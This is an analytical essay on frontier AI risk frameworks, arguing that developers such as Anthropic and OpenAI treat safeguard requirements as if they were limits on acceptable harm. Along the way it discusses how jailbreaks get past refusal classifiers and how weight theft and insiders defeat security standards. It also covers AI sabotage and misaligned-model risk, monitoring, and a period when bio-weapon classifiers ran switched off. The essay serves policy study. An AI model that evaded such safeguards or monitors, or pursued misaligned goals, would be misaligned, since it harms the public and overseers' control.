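# How AI risk frameworks conflate outcome thresholds with mitigations

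## Outcomes, capabilities and mitigations: three things a framework must state

An AI risk framework is a published document in which a developer or a government sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from AI, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Under most frameworks, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, and if the model has them, the developer must put protections in place before releasing it, or in some cases before training it further.

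The genre began in September 2023 with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals, proposed that a developer state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improved. It asked for five components: limits (the observations about dangerous capabilities that would indicate further scaling was unsafe), protections, evaluation procedures, a response in case protections could not keep up, and accountability. Anthropic released its first policy the same month, and OpenAI published a beta version of its own late that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety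 Policies* (2025).

Publishing a risk framework began as a voluntary practice and is now partly required by law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that the law has already inspired similar schemes in New York and Illinois. Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026, so any reading of a framework applies to a particular version.

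METR's original proposal linked what a model can do to the protections its developer has. It mentioned the harm those protections should prevent only in a phrase about measures "necessary to contain catastrophic risks". None of the five components in METR's summary called for the developer to state how much risk it would accept. If nobody states that limit, the protections can easily become a substitute for it.

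### The layers

An outcome threshold states how much harm, or what probability of harm, is unacceptable, without naming any measure against that harm. "No more than one chance in a thousand per year of an attack that kills a hundred people" would be an outcome threshold. Most published outcome thresholds are incomplete. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. The paper scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found no developer that expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

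An outcome threshold also needs a baseline. A developer can count all the harm people do with its model, or only the harm the model adds to what they could have done anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that counting only added harm can lead to "risk creep". Many models may each add a little, none enough to cross its own threshold, while the total keeps growing.

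A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires further action. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, named CBRN-3, which a model would cross if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Ability here is a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines capability thresholds as the points at which models may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". Crossing one therefore doesn't establish how dangerous the released product is with its safeguards on.

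A mitigation is any measure intended to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as a classifier that screens out dangerous requests, or security that prevents theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A control requirement is a checkable rule that a mitigation must be in place or must reach a stated level of performance. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) may succeed. An auditor can test such a rule without estimating how many people an attack would kill.

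Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations. The sufficiency claim states that, for a given model and use, the mitigations keep residual risk within the outcome threshold. This claim connects the other layers and is the part most often missing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes the same distinctions in different terms. It uses a "risk tolerance", "key risk indicators" as proxies for risk, and "key control indicators" as proxies for how well mitigations work. Developers are supposed to derive both sets of indicators from the tolerance by modelling the risk. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve had justified in advance the claim that its pairs of indicators would keep residual risk below its tolerance.

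### Risk as a sum over scenarios

Since the sufficiency claim is about risk, it needs some account of what risk is made of. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compute expected harm separately for each route by which an attack could happen, and then add up the routes:

expected harm = Σⱼ (Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ)

Here j runs over the routes, N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. They calculate AI's contribution as the sum with AI minus the sum without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same model but splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes.

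The layers apply to different parts of this formula. An outcome threshold caps the total without specifying the individual terms. A capability threshold mostly concerns P before any safeguards, because a model that explains a difficult step makes success more likely. A capable enough model can also attract more attackers or make each attack worse. A control requirement usually lowers P by removing part of the increase the model caused. Some controls lower N, for instance when a developer sells access only to customers it has vetted. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier for release conditions, which they set at 1 for a public interface. It falls below 1 for restricted access and can rise above 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy such a model and remove its safety layers.

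No layer determines how many people will try. A developer can only estimate that number, and the estimates are poor. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one attack scenario, and their answers varied much more on quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than on probabilities, partly because a probability cannot go above 1. Still, a classifier acts only on the term where the experts were closest together. One cannot assume that the other terms matter less, because across the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk.

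### An invented example

Suppose that 200 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and a new model raises each person's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points. The developer's outcome threshold is 0.1 additional successful attacks a year. Its control requirement is a classifier that blocks 95% of the uplift, meaning the help the model would otherwise give. These figures are invented, and the example assumes every attack does the same harm so that we can simply count attacks.

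The model would add 200 × 0.009 = 1.8 attacks a year without the classifier. The classifier lets through one twentieth of these, which leaves 0.09 a year, or about one extra attack every eleven years, and this is within the outcome threshold.

If the number of attempts rises to 2,000, the model adds 0.9 attacks a year, nine times the threshold, even though the classifier still blocks 95% of the uplift and any test of it would give the same result. To get back within 0.1, the developer would need a classifier that blocks more than 99.4% of the uplift. If only ten people a year made the attempt, the developer could switch the classifier off and the model would still add only 0.09 attacks a year.

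| Attempts per year | Uplift blocked | Control requirement (95%) met? | Added attacks per year | Within outcome threshold (0.1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | Yes | 0.09 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 95% | Yes | 0.9 | No |
| 10 | 0% | No | 0.09 | Yes |
| 200 | 0% | No | 1.8 | No |

A tenfold rise in attempts may not be far-fetched, because the model itself can increase them. In the scenarios of Murray and colleagues, AI changes the number of attackers as well as their success rate. The example also assumes that the classifier performs equally well however many people attack it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, note that safeguards can weaken after release, because many more people are then looking for ways round them and some will share what they find. The 95% assumed for the classifier may therefore be too high when there are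 2,000 attackers.

Clymer and colleagues also show how to argue a sufficiency claim properly. In their example, a developer argues that, given its safeguards, an AI assistant does not cause expected large-scale harm above some threshold T. The developer first pays a red team, people who try to break the safeguards, to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. This produces a curve relating hours spent to the number of requests answered. An "uplift model" then converts those hours into a lower chance of success for a novice attacker with limited time. It multiplies that chance by the expected number of attempts and the damage per success, then subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released the assistant. The developer compares the result with T before release and keeps testing afterwards.

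Their argument has gaps, which they list. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but that number changes in the example above. They write that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, here presumably by entering a high number of attempts. They also call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Still, a critic can find the number of attempts in the argument and dispute it, which they couldn't do if the developer stated only that the classifier blocks 95%.

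### A two-way test

Conflation means treating a control requirement as if it were the outcome threshold, so that the developer assumes the sufficiency claim and never argues for it. Two questions help to detect it. Take whatever a framework presents as its criterion of acceptable risk, and ask:

1. Could the developer meet this criterion while the harm still exceeded the outcome threshold?
2. Could the harm stay within the outcome threshold while the developer failed the criterion?

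For the 95% classifier, the answer to both questions is yes, as the second and third rows of the table show. A developer therefore needs an argument to infer the level of harm from the classifier's score. For the limit of 0.1 added attacks a year, the answer to both is no, because that limit is the outcome threshold. If a framework has no outcome threshold, one can still ask the questions using any plausible figure.

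Every control requirement will produce two yeses, so two yeses alone don't show that a framework conflates the layers. Developers need control requirements because nobody can observe next year's attacks when deciding on a release today. A developer conflates the layers when it treats 95% as the meaning of "acceptable risk" instead of explaining why 95% is enough for this model, with these users and roughly this many attackers. Giving that explanation keeps the layers apart, even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.

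The second question matters for two reasons, even though demanding an unnecessary control may seem harmless. First, a developer may be able to reduce the harm more cheaply in other ways. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure, which reduces the damage from an attack or its chance of success without changing the model. Second, a framework that does not distinguish unneeded controls from essential ones gives its developer no principled way to decide which to drop.

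Murray and colleagues argue that the usual "if-then" design, in which a test result triggers a set of mitigations, never measures risk itself, so developers cannot know how far the mitigations reduce it or justify that they are enough. That seems right when the design includes no risk estimate. But a developer can add one, so not every if-then framework conflates outcome thresholds with mitigations.

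### Faults that are not conflation

Vague wording is a separate problem from conflating outcomes with mitigations. Stelling and colleagues criticize thresholds that depend on "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful, and Google DeepMind's reference to a "heightened risk of severe harm", which it does not define. A developer could use such phrases and still state outcomes and controls separately. A developer could also set a precise rule, such as that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed, and conflate it with acceptable risk.

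A threshold may also be too high. If the developer in the example had chosen a limit of ten added attacks a year, the layers would still be distinct and the arithmetic sound, but most people would find that limit appalling. Organizations disagree about the level. The UK's National Risk Register sets the threshold for a catastrophic event at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, while xAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, uses more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion. Choosing between such figures is a question of values, which the two-way test doesn't address.

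Conflation is different from failure to carry out what a framework promises. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) describes implementation as sometimes mixed. An auditor finds such failures by comparing conduct with the text, but conflation is a defect in the text itself, so it remains even when a developer complies fully.

Omitting an outcome threshold leads to conflation in practice, even though the framework strictly has no stated threshold to confuse with mitigations. The developer still has to decide when a model is safe enough to release, and Stelling and colleagues argue that developers without explicit tolerances define acceptable risk implicitly, through the mitigations they choose. After their review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but that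 these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds.

### The word "threshold"

Published frameworks rarely use the terms defined above, and the word "threshold" is especially confusing. The Frontier Model Forum distinguished four types of threshold in its February 2025 brief.

| Type in the Forum's brief | What the developer looks at | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computing power spent on training | None; a filter for choosing which models to examine |
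| Capability threshold | What the model can do without mitigations | Capability threshold |
| Risk threshold | Estimated likelihood and size of harm | Outcome threshold |
| Outcome-based threshold | Whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to a listed catastrophe | A list of outcomes plus a test of capability |

The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise, for practical reasons. Compute is easy to measure, but small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. Risk thresholds are most directly linked to what happens to people, and aviation regulators use them, but those regulators can draw on accident data and well-understood failures that AI developers do not have. This is a persuasive case for using proxies in everyday decisions, but a weaker one for leaving the outcome unstated, because a proxy has to stand for some outcome.

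The Forum's "outcome-based threshold" includes a judgement about what the model can do, so it is not quite an outcome threshold in the sense used here. Its June 2025 report also lists "outcome-focused threshold" as another name for the test that a model must pass after the developer has added safeguards. Companies word that test differently. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, for example by preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the capability. Both questions concern residual risk, but Amazon's example is a control.

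Specialists classify the same threshold differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google calls this a Critical Capability Level, and METR lists Google's levels among capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues classify it as outcome-based and contrast it with OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which describe only what the model can do. Both labels fit because Google defines the capability by the harm it would add.

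## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Every version pairs dangerous capabilities with protections. Until early 2026, Anthropic could release a dangerous model once it had met a defined standard of safeguards. Since version 3.0, the policy has instead called for an argument about harm and listed safeguards only as things that argument will probably need. In that version, Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop if it fell short.

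### One name for models and safeguards

Anthropic built the early versions of the policy around the AI Safety Level, or ASL. In version 1.0, the term covered both a class of models and the safeguards for that class, so an ASL-3 model was one that needed ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

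Using the same name and number for models and safeguards made conflation easy. A developer could match level-3 safeguards to a level-3 model and feel finished without asking whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" only for safeguards. It added Capability Thresholds and, for each one, Required Safeguards, the standard that protections must meet once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to set an overall standard and let the company choose the technical measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the new requirements in its changelog as less prescriptive and "more outcome-focused".

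The requirements in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) vary in how directly they address harm. To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to demonstrate by red-teaming that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. This is much closer to a limit on harm than a rule about a classifier's accuracy. In the formula from the previous section, it limits how much the model raises P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not N, the number of attempts, so Anthropic could satisfy it while total harm rose. For the ASL-3 Security Standard, which concerns theft of the model's weights, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security or related tasks. That staffing level is a less direct measure of harm, because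 a company can reach it and still have its weights stolen.

Anthropic wrote that the Required Safeguards were "intended to mitigate risk" to acceptable levels, but the main text does not quantify those levels. The deployment standard called for evidence, chosen in advance, that the system was operating within "the accepted risk range", but did not state that range.

To release a model above a threshold, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) had to find that the safeguards met the standard. A second capability assessment had to show that the model was still well short of the next threshold. No step required anyone to compare the remaining risk with a limit. The sufficiency claim rested on the word "intended", so version 2.2 mostly conflates outcome and control in the sense defined earlier. The one clear exception is the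 AI R&D-4 threshold, which covers a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. For such a model, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard immediately, the policy required it to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not find such measures, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model that was at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

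### May 2025: the insider footnote

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and amended a single footnote. Later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time.

The footnote specified which thieves the ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop. According to Anthropic's log of updates, the only insiders it explicitly excluded before the change were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Afterwards it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. The footnote defines sophisticated insider risk as risk from someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered employees whose jobs gave them a way to reach the weights, though it still covered other employees. Elsewhere in version 2.2, Anthropic described the aim more broadly, as strong protection against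 "non-state attackers", which would include a disgruntled engineer acting alone.

Anthropic reasoned that the threats behind the standard did not require this protection. For the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns help with weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees who might be capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. For the AI R&D-4 threshold, the danger was sabotage inside the company by the AI system itself, and this generally does not depend on theft.

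This is the right kind of argument, because Anthropic claimed that it could drop a control without significantly increasing harm and gave reasons that a critic can examine. The reason about weapons looks weak, though. Few people can steal the weights, but a single thief could publish them, and then anyone could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, and version 2.2 requires it to do so promptly, but it can't recall a stolen copy. Theft could therefore be much rarer than a jailbreak and still add as much to the expected harm. The changelog entry contains no estimate for either route, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic is right.

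Critics of such changes object mainly to the timing. If a developer promises to meet a standard before it crosses a threshold, then narrows the standard shortly before crossing, the promise does not constrain it when it matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never risk adopting strict ones. But he thinks a change made in response to a pending event needs much stronger justification, and that developers should accept some real sacrifices even when they have come to think a rule is foolish. He was writing about changes Anthropic made in 2026, but the principle applies at least as well to those of May 2025.

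Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3, has since described confusion inside the company about what ASL-3 security meant. Some staff thought it meant that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic for the time Anthropic had. Others had in mind a lower standard that didn't cover sophisticated insiders. He thinks Anthropic probably met that standard even without one of its main new security measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. His account suggests that the choice of wording could decide whether Anthropic passed, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier wording.

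Suppose, for example, that the chance of someone stealing the weights in a given year is 1%, made up of 0.2% from outsiders and 0.8% from employees with access. The standard requires the chance of theft by anyone in scope to be below 0.5%. While employees with access are in scope, the developer fails and has to restrict the model. If the developer then moves those employees out of scope, the relevant figure drops to 0.2% and it passes, even though the total chance of theft is still 1%.

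The edit would turn a failed compliance audit into a passed one without changing the risk of harm. If theft adds little harm, 1% was already acceptable before the edit, and the old standard was too strict. But if theft could be catastrophic, 1% is still unacceptable, and the edit removed the only rule that would have forced the developer to act. The developer needs an outcome threshold to tell these cases apart, and version 2.2 did not have one.

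A smaller and more innocent example came in October 2024, when Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and had a sensible reason for the extension, since short deadlines had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Still, if a policy's only measure of success is compliance, that measure can't be used to tell a good revision from a convenient one.

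### Version 3 and the "strong argument"

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the old scheme into three parts. The first is a table of recommendations for the whole industry, with Anthropic's own plans alongside. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The third is a series of Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models every three to six months.

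The table has four rows, one for each kind of threat: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The first row, as it stands in version 3.4, separates the layers like this:

| Part of the row | Content | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Left column | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Capability threshold |
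| Right column, the "strong argument" | Individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the weights | Sufficiency claim, with an outcome stated in words |
| Right column, what this "will likely require" | Restrictions or rapid detection of misuse that are hard to get round, and precautions against opportunistic theft | Expected mitigations |
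| Middle column | Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | Control requirement |

Under the wording "will likely require", a developer that had every listed measure would still have to make the argument, because attackers might have become better at getting around those measures. A developer could also do without the listed measures if it could show the same result by other means. Under version 2.2, a developer only had to meet the standard.

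The outcome in this row is still vague because Anthropic does not say how large an increase in likelihood counts as significant. Anthropic also limits only the increase, so the Frontier Model Forum's warning about risk creep applies here too.

The middle column has a different problem. Anthropic says it *will* maintain its ASL-3 protections, but says only that it *expects* to keep meeting the criteria for the argument in the right column, and that it cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. Its firmest commitment in this row is therefore to a set of controls. That is understandable, since a company can more honestly promise to run a classifier than promise that nobody will defeat it. But an auditor who tested only Anthropic's promises would be testing mitigations.

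Anthropic explains in Appendix B why it stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future models. It still uses "ASL" for its current protections, but it found such lists "overly rigid" for capabilities that don't exist yet. It prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. Karnofsky similarly thinks people understand ASL-3 protections moderately well, because Anthropic runs them, but can say much less about what would give high assurance at higher levels. If governments asked him today what rules to impose, he would suggest something like US drug regulation, in which the company has to make the case that risks are low and has some freedom in how to make it.

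The row on automated research covers the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in May 2025. It recommends that a developer argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access will not gain much ability to cause catastrophic harm. The likely measures include controls that stop staff, including the chief executive, from evading an internal usage policy. The row does not reverse the earlier exclusion, because it is only a recommendation and applies to far more capable models. But it does state the purpose of the protection, which the old standard gave only in a footnote and a changelog.

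### Moving the capability thresholds

Anthropic kept redefining parts of the policy after it dropped fixed lists of controls. In versions 3.1 to 3.4, it mostly revised the capability thresholds and the procedures around the Risk Reports.

The threshold for novel weapons changed most in version 3.3, in May 2026. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. In its system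 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

This resembles what happened in May 2025, except that it involves a capability rather than a control. Two details complicate the comparison. First, Anthropic also lowered the required severity, from weapons far worse than COVID-19 to weapons comparable to it or worse, so a model could have crossed either the old or the new threshold without crossing the other. Second, Anthropic reported the uplift even though the threshold did not require it to act, so readers who dislike the new definition can still see the finding it left out. Mowshowitz considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at that path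 alone.

Anthropic has also had trouble defining the threshold for automated AI research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities, so in version 3.1 Anthropic specified the latter. In version 3.4 it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasons that progress that isn't speeding up gives less reason to expect an explosive acceleration, which is the danger the threshold is meant to address.

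### Karnofsky's account of the old policy

Karnofsky published his own explanation of version 3 on the day Anthropic released it. He argues that the old pairing of Capability Thresholds with Required Safeguards was meant to do three jobs at once: recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, give the public a way to assess risk, and push one company to build protections quickly. Version 3 divides these jobs among its recommendations, Risk Reports and Roadmap, respectively.

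He thinks the third job sometimes went well. Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons than it would have without such a policy, largely because everyone in the company knew leadership had publicly set the goal. Many departments had to cooperate, including some that had other priorities and had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked.

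The policy worked badly for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, which Karnofsky says people generally understood to mean protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would require ASL-4 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products so much that the effect would be similar. Everyone involved therefore knew that announcing a model had reached those capabilities could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities, or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

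If he is right, conflation can also distort how developers measure capability. A developer is supposed to assess what the model can do first and then choose the safeguards. When it cannot supply the required safeguards, it has a strong reason to go back and change its assessment.

Events around the same time are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so it was not relying on the threshold judgement alone. That was a good response to an uncertain judgement, and close to what Anthropic now does routinely in its Risk Reports.

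### What Anthropic gave up

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause if it could not secure a sufficiently dangerous model. In version 3, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

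Anthropic's main reply is that one company's restraint may not reduce risk. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It retained some conditional commitments. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the threshold for automated AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it can drop this requirement once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make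 such an argument. Both conditions are hard to verify, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to do so.

Karnofsky adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts, on the company's behalf, some of the blame for the impression that it had bound itself. He also doubts that any frontier company would slow down by much on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old promise was worth less than it seemed. Some ask what any commitment is worth if its author can revise it, and he answers that version 3 took about a year of effort. That much effort does discourage revision, but amending a footnote presumably takes far less than a full rewrite.

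The objection is still reasonable, because Anthropic could have made one change without the other. It could have adopted the "strong argument" standard and promised to stop whenever it could not meet it. Karnofsky considered having the company publish Risk Reports while keeping its old commitments. He thought this was possible, but expected the same pressure to distort the reports, since each would have to conclude that the company was in compliance. He seems right about the pressure, but it would arise under any binding limit, including a well-defined outcome threshold, as long as the company judges its own compliance. That may be a reason to have someone else judge it, and Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate.

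For now, a bad finding mostly means that Anthropic must disclose more and get approval. If it finds that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on the claim that its own models add little, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If that claim plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with some oversight of the company. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the text forces the reports to be good, but he hopes that comparison between companies will make them good.

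### How the Risk Reports state residual risk

In its reports, Anthropic must analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each threat, say whether the model has crossed the relevant threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small compared with everyone else's, which partly addresses the worry about risk creep.

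Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model does or plans something that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find clearly objectionable. As Mowshowitz sets out the argument, Anthropic splits the risk it covers into three kinds of misalignment: known problems, unknown severe ones that would appear across a broad range of inputs, and unknown severe ones that appear only in particular contexts. It then breaks each into three factors:

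risk = Σᵢ (pᵢ × Hᵢ × uᵢ)

Here i runs over the three kinds, p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm which mitigations fail to prevent. This separates the layers cleanly because monitoring and security enter only through u. A better monitor therefore lowers the risk without anyone treating the monitor as the goal.

Anthropic, however, describes the factors in words, which can't be multiplied. For example, it calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and widespread "very unlikely", and says that if it did exist, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. "Very unlikely" could mean one in a hundred or one in a thousand, a tenfold difference. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition, and he would lean towards "medium" himself. He also finds it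 inconsistent that Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low" for the total risk, but rates one part of that total, the risk from misalignment that someone introduces on purpose, higher, as "low".

The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Revising a risk estimate for that reason is reasonable, and a fixed list of controls does not allow for it. But Anthropic weighs the risk against the benefits each time, and the policy does not specify what rating would be high enough to make it stop.

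METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's sabotage report that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, METR (2026) traced the "very low" rating to Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR noted that most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were already saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to be informative, so they provided little support for the claim.

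The August report also corrected the February one, which Anthropic had written without considering the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and many of the vendors who supplied the contractors had no screening that could stop someone with bad intentions.

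Version 2.2, which was in force for most of that time, allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a model with weaker safeguards only if other controls, such as vetting and logging, gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic appears to have broken this rule from the month it activated ASL-3.

The gap looks less serious when judged by harm. Anthropic used a model to scan every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It still raised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar failures had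 gone unnoticed.

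## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra decision

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025. The second version separates capabilities, harms and safeguards more clearly than most developers' frameworks do. But it does not state how much risk may remain once the safeguards are working, and OpenAI postponed deciding what safeguards its most dangerous class of model would need. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model of that class, GPT-6 Astra.

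### Version 1: a risk score after mitigation

In version 1, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several categories of danger, once without mitigations and once with them. It could deploy a model only if the rating with mitigations was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that version 1 also set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee these decisions.

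This looks like a limit on residual risk, because the rating that counted was the one after mitigation. But OpenAI planned to get that rating by repeating its tests of dangerous capabilities on the model with its safeguards on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls this "totally inadequate". Safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, but a user who jailbreaks the model can get around them.

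Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions about making a weapon, and only 3 after OpenAI trains it to refuse. Its rating might fall from high to low, yet anyone with a good jailbreak could still get most of the 80 answers. The second score mainly reflects people who give up at the first refusal, who were probably never the main danger. OpenAI could have met its criterion while the risk from determined attackers stayed almost the same. This is conflation in the sense defined earlier, because a mitigation's score on an easy test was used as a measure of the remaining risk.

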